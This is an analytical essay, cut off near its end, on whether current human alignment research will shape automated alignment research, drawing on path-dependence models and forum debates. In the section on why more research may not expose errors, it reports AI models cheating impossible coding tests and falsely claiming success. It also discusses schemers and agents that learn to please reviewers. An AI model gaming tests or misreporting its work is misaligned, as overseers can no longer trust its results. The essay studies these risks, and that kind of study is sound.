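# Will today's human alignment research steer the automated research that follows it?

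## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and of checking that they do. Until recently people did nearly all of it. AI systems now read papers, propose methods, run experiments and report scores, and the companies that build them plan to hand over more of the work. The question is whether the problems people pick today, the ways they measure success and the papers they write will steer automated research for years. The automated researchers may instead soon find better approaches of their own and abandon the ones people started with.

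Vladimir_Nesov (2025) posed an early version of the question in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov argued that even a very incomplete research programme is worth developing, because people could later direct capable AI systems to work on it. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Charbel-Raphaël commented that if the programme is flawed, passing it on might entrench bad ideas. Both writers assume that what people produce now will have some influence on the research that follows. Almost no study measures that influence across the whole process, so most of the evidence bears on individual steps.

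### Alignment research and its automation

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the field into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments, given some notion of the aim. Conceptual research involves working out what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it, and relies on theory and judgement. Direct alignment work involves making a particular AI system better behaved, for instance by changing its training data. Cotton-Barratt considers empirical research the most obvious fit for the AI systems now arriving. If that is right, people may continue to do conceptual research for some time after agents have taken over most of the experiments, and much of their influence would come from that conceptual work.

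One research problem can serve as an example throughout. People may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this in miniature, researchers take a weak model and a strong one, and let the weak model label the examples on which the strong model trains. As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains, the weak model stands in for human supervisors and the strong one for the system they must oversee. The strong model might simply copy its teacher's mistakes. It might also draw on what it already knows and end up better than its teacher. The score for this is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

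PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 75% right, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and iterates with little human help. An "automated alignment researcher", or AAR, does this on alignment problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe one cycle of this work in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agent first reads a survey of earlier methods compiled by other agents, a leaderboard of what its peers have tried, and the results of a new web search. It ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper before any result exists, so that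 it cannot fit its explanation to the outcome. A monitoring system checks the code against the rules and the write-up. The agent then trains a model with its method, and a separate program scores the model on test examples that the agent never sees. The score and the code go on a shared forum, where other agents can copy or extend them. The agent then starts again in a new session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

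In one cycle of the example, an agent might read on the forum that a colleague had some success by trusting the weak teacher only on examples where the teacher was confident. The agent might then propose training on those examples first and on the doubtful ones later. It would train the strong model that way, send the model's predictions to a remote server, get back a PGR and post what it found.

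The cycle depends on the scoring step. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call a task outcome-gradable when an automatic score can measure success at it, and they stress that most alignment research is not outcome-gradable. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, at the other extreme, have no clear criteria, and people make systematic errors in judging them. Raising PGR on a fixed dataset is outcome-gradable, while deciding whether a small model's labels are a fair stand-in for human supervision is fuzzy. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, concludes that people can delegate tasks that have a numerical score but still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

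By late 2026 agents do much of the work in this cycle but make few of the decisions, at least at the one company that has published detailed figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, which included deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating the findings. Output had grown in every phase since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share, and people still set the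 priorities and judged which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area. All of this concerns AI research in general, of which alignment is a small part.

### Framing, agenda and direction

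People can influence later research at several levels.

A problem framing is the choice of what counts as the problem and how to measure success. In the example, the framing is that overseeing a more capable system resembles training a strong model on a weak model's labels, and that a higher PGR means progress. Someone with the same worry could instead ask how to get a model to reveal what it knows, which the field calls eliciting latent knowledge, and never compute a PGR.

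A research agenda is the body of work that develops from a framing, including its favoured methods and open questions. The weak-to-strong agenda already has a founding paper from 2023 and a few standard methods, several of which Wen and colleagues gave their agents as baselines. One trains only on the labels the weak teacher is confident about. Another draws out the strong model's own knowledge without any labels. A third trains the strong model to write critiques that help its teacher. One open question is whether a method that works on one dataset will work on another, or on a much larger model.

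A research direction is one approach within an agenda, such as reweighting training examples or using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) to find better labels. People can assign a direction to an agent, as Anthropic did in its weak-to-strong study, or let the agent pick one.

An agent can drop a direction after a few bad scores. Leaving the agenda is harder, because the agent has to consider methods other than the ones that dominate its reading. The framing is harder still to escape, because it determines what the score measures. An agent could raise PGR for a thousand rounds without learning from the scores that PGR was the wrong thing to raise. So an experiment in which agents abandon the directions people gave them is only weak evidence that they would abandon a bad framing.

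### Path dependence and lock-in

The vocabulary for lasting effects of early choices comes mostly from economics. Douglas Puffert, of the University of Warwick, defines path dependence as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, rather than simply on current conditions. The standard example is the railways. George Stephenson, the British engineer, built early lines with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he knew that width from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured broader track, but more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's width because each new line had to connect with the old ones.

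The economist Paul David named three conditions that produce such persistence, and each has a plausible counterpart in research. First, the parts of a system must fit together, as wheels fit track. In the example, the datasets, baseline code and PGR score fit together. Second, a technique must become more useful as more people use it. Papers that report PGR, for example, become easier to compare with others as more of them report it. Third, past investment must be hard to undo, as when people have spent years learning a method. These similarities do not establish that research behaves like a railway.

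A model published by Brian Arthur in 1989 and described by Puffert illustrates the mechanism with numbers. Adopters arrive one after another and choose technique A or technique B. With no earlier users, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 to some adopters, while the rest value A at 8 and B at 10. Every ten earlier users of a technique add 1 to its value for everybody. While the two counts stay close, each newcomer follows personal taste. Once A leads by more than 20 users, its lead is worth more than the 2-point difference in taste, so every later newcomer chooses A, including those who prefer B. Which technique wins depends on who happened to arrive early, and neither needs to be better than the other.

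At that point the process has reached lock-in, which is path dependence so strong that leaving the chosen path is very difficult or does not happen. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), two economists sceptical of the idea, use the term more narrowly to mean being stuck with a worse option when a better one is known and easy to switch to. The wider sense suits research better because people seldom know which framing is best when they choose one.

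To ask whether research is path dependent, we also have to decide what counts as a "current condition". For automated research, the conditions are the facts about AI systems, the available computing power and the ability of the researchers, while earlier papers are part of the history. If a 2026 paper that still exists in 2030 counted as one of the conditions of 2030, hardly anything would be path dependent.

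### The counterfactual test

Had people chosen differently, would automated research have ended up somewhere else, and for how long?

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a way to quantify this. Persistence, T, is how long a state of affairs lasts once an event has brought it about. Contingency is ΔT/T, where ΔT is how much longer the world spends in that state because of the event. Significance is the value, good or bad, that each unit of this extra time adds. The product of the three is the difference the event made.

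Suppose that people adopt PGR today and automated researchers use it for ten years. If people had never thought of it, the agents would have invented the same measure two years later and dropped it on the same date. Persistence is then ten years and contingency is 2/10, or 0.2. If each extra year with PGR wastes one unit of work, the early choice wastes 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2 units, rather than the 10 wasted over the whole period. If nobody would otherwise have invented PGR, contingency is 1 and the early choice wastes all 10.

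Long use alone therefore does not prove influence. Automated researchers might work on weak-to-strong training for a decade because it is a good problem that any competent researcher would find. Testing for influence requires running the same agents with the same computing power from a different human starting point. Researchers can do this for a direction, over hours or days. Nobody can rerun the history of the field with another framing, so evidence about a framing's influence has to come from models, publication records and the histories of other sciences.

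"For how long" also needs a unit, which could be calendar time or the amount of research done. If agents do in a month what used to take people a year, an error that survives for three months has three years' worth of research resting on it.

### How early choices reach automated researchers

There are at least six routes.

- Training data: models learn from the papers and forum posts that people have published, and may pick up a leaning toward certain ideas, an inherited prior, before anyone gives them a task.
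- Papers read at work: an agent that surveys the literature before it proposes anything draws its candidates largely from what people have already written up.
- Instructions: the person who sets the task can name the problem, suggest where to start and rule methods out.
- Benchmarks and scores: people choose or build the tests, and an agent that works to raise a score pursues whatever the score rewards.
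- Tools and hardware: agents begin with existing code, models and chips, and ideas that suit these have an advantage whatever their merit, which is the point of the phrase "hardware lottery".
- People who judge results and allot computing power: as Nikola Jurkovic noted in a comment on Vladimir_Nesov's post, agents are unlikely to pursue a line of research that the leaders of their laboratory do not respect.

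Experiments are harder to interpret because blocking one route leaves the others open. Chen and colleagues compared agents that started from a human researcher's idea with agents that chose their own direction, and they point out that both groups read the same literature first. Their comparison isolates the effect of an instruction. It cannot show what agents would do without any exposure to human ideas, and no such agents exist because every language model learns from human writing.

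### Fading, harmless persistence and misdirection

Debates about early influence tend to run together three different outcomes.

The effects of early choices may fade. Liebowitz and Margolis describe this as the usual expectation in economics, where small early variations average out or opposing forces counteract them. In the example, automated researchers would try PGR, notice that it predicts little of what people care about, and replace it. A few years later, the field would look the same as if nobody had proposed PGR.

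Early choices may also persist without doing harm. For example, the agents might keep using the dataset that people happened to pick for the first studies, when another would have worked equally well.

Alternatively, early choices could persist and mislead researchers. Suppose the best methods for raising PGR work only because a small model's errors are easy to spot, while human supervisors' errors are not. Scores would climb for years without any progress on the problem they were meant to represent. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish two cases. In one, nobody could have known better at the time, and the result is regrettable and hard to change. In the other, a better path was feasible and people failed to take it. Only in the second case could people have avoided the error with what they knew, so anyone who wants to act on the question today has to ask which case they face.

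Whether an early choice lasts and whether it does harm are separate questions that are easily confused, as the debate over the QWERTY keyboard shows. David argued that QWERTY survives because typists and typewriter buyers settled on it early, even though a better layout, Dvorak's, appeared in the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious and that its advantage is small at most. Both sides accept that QWERTY lasted. They disagree largely about whether it did any harm, and how long it lasted is not evidence either way. Similarly, if automated research agents keep returning to methods from the human literature, the literature may be keeping them from better methods, or the methods may be good. Telling which requires a measure of quality that does not come from the same literature.

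## The arguments for and against lasting influence

Automated researchers have not yet taken over a whole field, so much of the debate about early influence rests on argument rather than observation. Most of these arguments have appeared in forum posts and essays since April 2025. Each relies on at least one factual premise about AI systems or the companies that run them, and some of those premises are easier to check now than when the arguments were published.

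### The case for unfinished agendas

Alignment researchers commonly argue that if very capable AI is only a few years away, research that needs decades to become useful looks like a waste, and people should work on things that companies can use soon. Vladimir_Nesov was answering this argument, and gave as examples of slow research decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have beliefs and goals. Research with nearer uses includes interpretability and AI control, which surrounds a model with safeguards so that it can do little harm even if it is untrustworthy.

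Nesov's defence of the slow research has four premises:

1. AI systems will at some point be able to advance research that people could not finish in time, and people will still have a say in what those systems work on.
2. How well people can direct the systems along a line of research depends on how well somebody already understands that line.
3. Work done now, however incomplete, adds to the lines that people understand well enough to hand over.
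4. Without such lines, people would have to leave more of the choice to the AI's own judgement.

Nesov implicitly assumes that relying on the AI's judgement would be worse, which is plausible while nobody can verify that judgement. If all this holds, agent foundations may be worth pursuing even for someone certain that capable AI will arrive soon.

Researchers could test the second premise by giving some agents a well-developed account of a research direction and others a one-line hint, then comparing the results. If the hint worked equally well, years of human preparation would have added little. One commenter asked whether this might be true of very ambitious ideas, such as emulating a human brain in software without first scanning one. Finishing such a project might require so much work by superintelligent AI that the human head start would be negligible. Contingency would then be close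 to zero, because the agents would have finished at about the same time without the human work. Another commenter pointed out that the strategy assumes the same approaches are fruitful for people and for AI. If agents would do best with methods that no person would think of, human agendas could lead them away from their own strengths.

Brief influence would be enough for Nesov's argument. If the first year of automated research largely settles how safe the next systems are, agents need to follow an agenda only for that year.

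### Who chooses what the agents work on

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Vladimir_Nesov that an agenda achieves nothing until someone puts agents to work on it. Either a laboratory's leaders must choose it, or they must have delegated the choice to agents who do. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should focus on their credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would help, because otherwise their work will probably be wasted. He allowed for two exceptions. The agents might recognise the value of an unpopular direction and persuade the leaders to give it computing power, or they might have so much freedom that they need no permission.

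If Jurkovic is right, early research influences later work largely through reputation. Leaders would assign agents to a flawed agenda with respected backers over a sound one without them. The premise is that leaders allocate computing power according to their own opinion of each direction. OpenAI's account of its research in 2026, in which people still set the priorities, fits that premise, but it does not show which directions they turned down.

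John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. He argued that no laboratory has a large lead and none keeps its best models private for long. As long as one laboratory sells access to a model near the frontier, outsiders can instruct that model to work on any agenda. He concluded that researchers should learn to use AI researchers well and worry less about convincing executives.

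A commenter named Teixeira answered that laboratories do have an advantage in computing power, and that once AI can automate research, they will devote more of that power to their own projects than to customers, so outsiders will fall behind. Wentworth replied that at least five companies have plenty of computing power and only one of them needs to sell. He also doubted that computing power limits alignment research much. Teixeira was concerned about relative speed, since faster alignment research outside the laboratories helps little if the development of dangerous AI speeds up even more. Another participant suggested that companies might stop selling their best models altogether if a model were too useful for cyberattacks, or so good at running businesses that its owner would earn more by keeping it. If progress accelerated, a 90-day delay in public access could mean a very large difference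 in ability.

Events since then have weakened Wentworth's premise about access. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, expects that some of the most capable models will not be widely available for significant periods after their development. Companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack strong security, or may not have the sole say in who gets access. Resolution also wants to raise an initial $100–150 million, partly because automated research uses so much computing power. It has an obvious interest in arguing for a large, well-funded organisation, but it set out to do what Wentworth recommended and has concluded that access and money are serious obstacles.

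Its founders also believe that most safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. If they are right and outsiders cannot keep up, the agendas that reach the most agents will be the few that companies already favour.

### Handing on a flawed agenda

Charbel-Raphaël's objection to Vladimir_Nesov concerned lost time as well as entrenchment. He accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing. But he guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful, and he objected that it takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. He didn't explain how he arrived at the factor of ten. Whether a reduction of that size changes which project is more valuable depends on how far apart they were to begin with. It would put a theory project worth ten units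 behind an empirical one worth two, but a theory project worth a hundred would stay ahead.

He also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested in long-term theory would welcome an argument that it still matters. That is a reason to examine the premises closely, but it does not show that any of them is false.

The worry about entrenchment depends on whether agents can detect flaws in what they receive. If they can, they will treat a bad agenda as one more hypothesis and discard it. Otherwise they may build on it for a long time, and the influence Nesov hopes for will do damage. Charbel-Raphaël suggested giving agents less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods and verification. That would improve the instructions, but a published agenda left out of them would still be in the training data, and an agent using its own judgement may still favour it.

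*What just happened?*, a critical essay on the recent history of alignment research, offers a possible case of entrenchment among people. The essay is mostly about how alignment researchers helped make AI more capable, and part of that history is "prosaic AI alignment", a framing that Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s. Christiano argued that people might build human-level AI with existing techniques, without any deep new insight into intelligence, and that researchers could already study how to align such a system. According to the essay, this framing treated aligning prosaic AI and understanding intelligence as opposing choices, and so implicitly excluded the possibility that people might build an AI system without understanding intelligence and then use a theory of intelligence to align it. The essay also says that when Christiano's predictions about gradual progress turned out well,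 people took this as support for the research strategy of OpenAI, where he worked, although the predictions and the strategy were separate matters.

This is a reconstruction by one participant, who now favours the option that the framing supposedly excluded. Researchers might have neglected that option anyway because it was hard to make progress on. The case still illustrates how a framing can narrow a field without anyone arguing against the alternatives.

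### If research labour becomes abundant

Others expect early choices to matter less as research labour stops being scarce. Wen and colleagues describe a field with far more exciting directions than people to pursue them, so work on one takes people away from another. Some directions may have been neglected only because there were too few researchers. If agents supplied as much labour as laboratories could power, they could return to those directions, and they could learn within weeks that a popular one is unproductive. An early choice would then decide little beyond what agents try first.

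Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) develops an idea from the researcher Jan Leike that supports this view. Leike proposed that people first aim for a "minimum viable product" for alignment instead of a complete solution. Carlsmith defines this product as AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could also build this more modest system, so it cannot be the harder goal. Once built, it could do whatever the best people would have done, and much faster. Human research would only have to be good enough to build it. Any remaining errors would pass to AI researchers that are as able as the people who made them and have far more working time.

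But "top human level" depends on whose standard the agents must meet, since experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Suppose a company trains its agents on the judgements of researchers who favour the weak-to-strong agenda. The agents could match those researchers in every respect, including the belief that a rising PGR means progress. Carlsmith also discusses training an AI to imitate one excellent researcher so faithfully that people could trust it where they cannot check its work. The AI would then learn the researcher's framing along with the skill. He lists a shortage of data as another obstacle, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. With so few examples, each early one may have more influence than it would in an older science.

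Correction also requires telling good research from bad. Carlsmith expects this to be easiest where a number measures success. He expects it to be harder in what he calls normal science, though experiments and mathematics still constrain ideas there and people have a good record of reaching agreement. It is hardest in conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people can only think and argue, and disagreements persist for a very long time. Choosing how to frame a problem is largely conceptual, so abundant labour would probably correct mistaken research directions well before mistaken framings.

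Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve how people check conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice them. They could also withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data, then have physicists from other specialties try to reproduce the results with the model's help. Some conceptual questions may become empirical on their own, as several claims about deceptive AI did once models were capable enough to test. In a reply under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agreed that market pressure will help, since companies want AI that is good at ordinary science, which includes conceptual thinking.

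None of this is certain to work in time. Abundant labour can correct an early error only if it arrives before somebody relies on the error. Carlsmith warns that even people who have such a system could run out of time or fail to give it enough computing power and staff.

David Demitri Africa draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. He argues that as carrying out research gets cheaper, senior researchers with good taste and the ability to set directions become much more valuable. If one person's choice of problem directs a thousand agents instead of two assistants, a bad choice wastes five hundred times as much work. The disagreement depends on whether agents get better at choosing problems as well as working on them. Resolution's founders think models do not yet have the tacit knowledge of the best human researchers. They plan to give human experts many chances to exercise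 their taste, and to collect data from which models can learn it. If this works, the models will choose problems somewhat as those experts do.

### Doing the engineering later

In the comment on Vladimir_Nesov's post, Jurkovic also advised putting off engineering-heavy projects until engineering is quick relative to other work. Suppose a researcher has one project that needs twelve months of engineering and another that needs twelve months of thinking about how to define a problem. Each year, AI tools halve the time that engineering takes but do nothing to speed up the thinking. If the researcher starts with the engineering, the two projects take 24 months in total. Starting with the definition reduces the engineering to six months and the total to 18.

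People who follow this advice will leave behind more definitions and agendas, and fewer datasets and less code. Early human influence would then depend more on framings, which are what agents are least likely to discard because of a bad score. But the advice is in tension with Jurkovic's other point, that engineering-heavy results can be especially easy for others to appreciate, because a direction needs that kind of credibility for leaders to adopt it.

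The advice assumes that AI improves faster at engineering than at choosing and defining problems. OpenAI's figures up to August 2026 support that assumption for now, since high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. If agents became as good at choosing and defining problems as at engineering, people would have the same reason to postpone both kinds of work. They could not postpone all of the choosing and defining, however, because an agenda can shape what agents choose only if it exists before they choose.

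### Why more research may not expose the errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed challenge to the hope that abundant labour will correct early mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues leave aside deliberate sabotage and assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that automated research could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

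They picture a succession of agents. People and the current agent study how to align the next one and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, people deploy the agent, which then helps to assess its successor. People do less of the research at each stage.

Producing the assessment involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on judging what a test result implies about a system's alignment and on combining pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. In a footnote they add steering a body of research, which means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. To leave a bad agenda, automated researchers would need this ability. If people's judgement of research steering is systematically flawed,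 their approval cannot reliably train agents to do it well.

Training agents on reviewers' approval could make the problem worse, because agents learn to produce what reviewers accept, and the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. If the reviewers all took a framing for granted, work that questioned it might score badly, and agents would learn not to question it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent their own research paradigms and measures of success instead of relying on human framings, while people act more like a funding body that judges the results. But they think the agents' measures are more likely than human ones to have flaws that are hard to spot, and a flawed measure would affect every later study that tried to score well on it. The first capable automated researchers might then make the early choices that last longest.

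The failures the paper cites come mostly from work that is easier to check. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Companies have since released newer models, and cheating on a coding task is very different from misjudging a research agenda. The paper's claim that people are bad at steering research relies on episodes from the history of science, such as physicists' long belief in a light-carrying aether.

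Correlated errors make the problem harder to see. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes ten papers that each provide evidence that its successor is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, if each paper independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if the shared theory had a 10% chance of being false, and all ten papers would be wrong if it were, that chance would be at least one in ten. Someone who counted the papers without noticing the shared theory would be far too confident that the successor is safe.

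These correlations can arise when agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, or studies share assumptions and methods. An early human framing could become an assumption that thousands of studies share. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be more correlated than human research, but they don't measure the difference. Its size matters because human researchers also read the same papers and learn from the same teachers.

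### Whether alignment has safe feedback

In most sciences, later experiments expose errors of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this, because an over-optimistic safety assessment may not be exposed until a misaligned system is deployed. They draw on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note by their colleague Griffin, which describes a trade-off between getting direct feedback and getting it safely. For example, giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results.

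Developers of AI that makes money can move along this scale gradually. They can train a system to trade with pretend money, then with real money, then to raise the value of a company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, and a developer can survive several failures. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training, so alignment researchers must rely on indirect tests. Their framing of the problem partly determines which of these tests they trust.

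How serious this is depends on how much tests of today's systems reveal about far more capable ones. Griffin identifies that question as a central disagreement, along with how smoothly AI will progress. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods can be tested properly at every step, and errors may surface while they are still easy to fix. A commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* thought this likely, because progress has so far been rapid but continuous and the gaps between releases have been shrinking.

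Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis and co-founded Resolution, expects a sharper change. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he predicted a "phase shift" as AI passes human level, and noted that there are no data from beyond that point. He recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022, which was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after some training on poetry. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably. Irving agreed that they might, but thought it unwise to rely on this. One old chatbot is not enough to settle the question, which Irving and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, already disagreed about in 2018 or 2019. Experience with real models since then has not resolved their dispute.

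Some parts of alignment do have safe feedback. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Irving gave the example of debate, an approach in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a less capable judge find the right answer. Beth Barnes tested it at OpenAI with people in every role, arguing about physics problems. She found and fixed several flaws in the procedure, but one remained. A dishonest debater could win with a false argument so complicated that neither debater could locate the mistake. The experiment was inexpensive and harmless, yet it exposed a serious weakness in an early agenda. Resolution still includes debate in its plans, although Irving says that nobody has a good solution to the problem. Continuing to work on debate may be justified persistence or entrenchment, depending largely on whether someone eventually finds a solution.

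Resolution hopes that mathematics can provide more feedback that is safe to obtain. Researchers can find out that a method fails in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligence without building a superintelligence. The founders suggest that a proof is worth a thousand experiments as a filter for automated research. However, somebody has to choose the model's simplifying assumptions, and that choice can introduce a mistaken framing. The founders accept that proofs about toy models will always leave room for doubt.

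People could measure how well agents steer research. Bowkis and colleagues propose taking the notes, code and meeting records of research projects completed after a model's training data ends, and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. A good result for the agents would support the hope that they can correct the agendas they inherit. The comparison would work best for agents that steer about as well as the original team. If an agent chose a better route than the team's, the judges might mark it down because they would be grading it against what the team found.

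## Mathematical models of how research directions persist

How researchers choose what to work on next partly determines whether abundant research labour would correct an early mistake. If they mostly follow what others have done, more labour may only produce more of the same. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers of science have built simple models of these choices. None of the models concerns automated alignment research, but they let us calculate how much research it would take to undo a bad start, given an assumption about how researchers choose.

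### Increasing returns

Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) sets out an early version of the model in which newcomers with different tastes choose between techniques A and B. It tracks A's lead, which is the number of A's users minus the number of B's. If popularity doesn't affect a technique's value, everyone follows their own taste and the lead goes up or down by one at random. The lead can become large, but it becomes negligible as a fraction of all users, so the market ends up evenly split. The market also ends up evenly split if popularity lowers a technique's value, as with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. The lead eventually becomes irreversible only if popularity raises a technique's value.

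In the earlier example, either technique needed a lead of more than 20 users to win everybody over. The lead follows a random walk, so reaching 21 takes 441 newcomers on average (21 squared). If the people who prefer B care only half as much about the difference, A needs a lead of 11, B still needs 21, and A wins about two times in three. Someone who knows everybody's tastes can calculate these odds, but cannot predict the winner without knowing the order in which people arrive.

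Arthur also considered what a government could do about a bad outcome. After lock-in, each new user widens the gap in value between the techniques, so a small subsidy for the losing one has no effect, and a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the winner. If research behaves similarly, a modest grant for a neglected agenda would achieve more before a field settles than afterwards.

Two competing techniques can both survive, without lock-in, if the benefits of popularity level off. Ring and mule cotton-spinning machines shared the market until the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades. Adopters in Arthur's model also choose once and keep what they chose, whereas an automated researcher can drop a direction in its next session. The model therefore fits benchmarks and shared code, which are hard to replace, better than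 it fits individual projects. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also noted that beliefs about what others will choose can strengthen lock-in, as when researchers adopt a benchmark because they expect everyone else to report results on it.

### Copying in proportion to past work

The Pólya urn model is a better starting point for individual projects. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red ball represents a project in direction A, and each black ball a project in direction B. The probability that a new project follows a given direction therefore equals that direction's share of all past projects.

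The share of red balls settles to a fixed value, but that value is random (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). If the process starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so a second run would probably settle at a different share.

The early draws have the most influence on A's final share. The first project moves that share from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose nine of the first ten projects happen to follow A, so that the urn holds ten red balls and two black. The chance that B finishes with the larger share is then below 0.6%, however long research continues, even though neither direction is better.

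### Adding exploration

Now let a share e of projects ignore past work and choose between the two directions by tossing a coin, while the rest copy as before. Write n for the total number of projects and L for A's lead. The coin-tossers add nothing to the expected lead, because they choose A and B equally often. A copier adds L/n on average. So with each new project:

expected change in L = (1 − e) × L/n

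A lead L that follows this rule grows roughly as n to the power 1 − e, so the expected imbalance between the directions, L/n, shrinks roughly as n to the power −e. To halve it, total research must grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/e. That factor is about 1,000 if one project in ten explores (e = 0.1) and four if half of them do (e = 0.5).

In a field with 100 projects, 90 of them in direction A, A's expected share would still be 70% after about 100,000 projects if e is 0.1. The field would reach that total in ten years if the number of projects doubled every year, or in three if agents multiplied it by ten every year.

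In this model, any exploration, however small, eventually brings the shares back to half and half. The mathematician David Freedman proved this in 1965, and Pemantle remarks that many people find it counterintuitive. It holds even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, but the return can be very slow. With those numbers, e is about 0.002, and halving the imbalance would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as much research.

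Freedman also found a threshold at e = 0.5. Below it, the early draws permanently affect the size of the lead, even as the lead becomes small relative to the total, whereas above it, random variation in later draws outweighs their effect. In *On a class of random walks with reinforced memory*, Baur (2019) found sharp transitions in a related family of models, in which repeating a past step makes that step more likely to be repeated again, much as a citation can attract more citations.

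Copying in exact proportion to past work is a special case, and slightly stronger conformity changes the result. Suppose an agent picks three past projects at random and follows whichever direction most of them took. Without exploration, one direction ends up with all the projects. If 10% of projects explore (e = 0.1), the field settles with about 94% of projects in one direction. The shares return to an even split only if at least a third of projects explore. An agent that surveys the literature and adopts the most common method may follow something closer to this rule than to Pólya's.

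### Adding feedback

The model so far assumes that neither direction is better, and exploration only evens out the amount of work in each. If one direction were better, this would be a limited correction, since half the work would still follow the worse one. For the better direction to take over, researchers need some sign that it is better.

Suppose each project in the better direction attracts 1 + s times as many followers as a project in the other, so that s = 0.1 means 10% more followers. Pemantle gives a theorem for an urn in which one colour receives larger additions than the other. It implies that the number of projects in the better direction grows in proportion to the number in the worse one raised to the power 1 + s. The odds, or the ratio of the first number to the second, therefore grow roughly as n to the power s when s is small, where n is the total number of projects.

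The better direction catches up extremely slowly when its advantage, s, is small. If it starts with 10 of 100 projects and s is 0.1, the total amount of research must grow to about six billion times its starting size before the better direction draws level. The total must grow to about 150 times its starting size if s is 0.5, and to about 16 times if s is 1, which means good work attracts twice as many followers.

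Exploration and feedback work much better together. If both e and s are 0.1, the better direction grows from a tenth of all work to half by the time total research has grown roughly 80,000-fold, and its share eventually settles near 68%. Explorers keep starting projects in the better direction that others can notice and copy. But they also keep starting some in the other direction, so the better direction's share stays below 100%.

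The value of s depends on what researchers can observe. It could be large for tasks with gradable outcomes, because a better method visibly scores higher. When researchers are choosing between framings, s may be close to zero, since each framing has its own measure of success. It could even be negative if the accepted score rewards the worse approach, in which case more research would increase that approach's share. If both e and s are zero, increasing the volume of research does not correct anything.

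### How long past work counts

These very large numbers depend on the assumption that the first project in the urn always counts as much as the latest one. New work therefore has to outweigh everything that came before.

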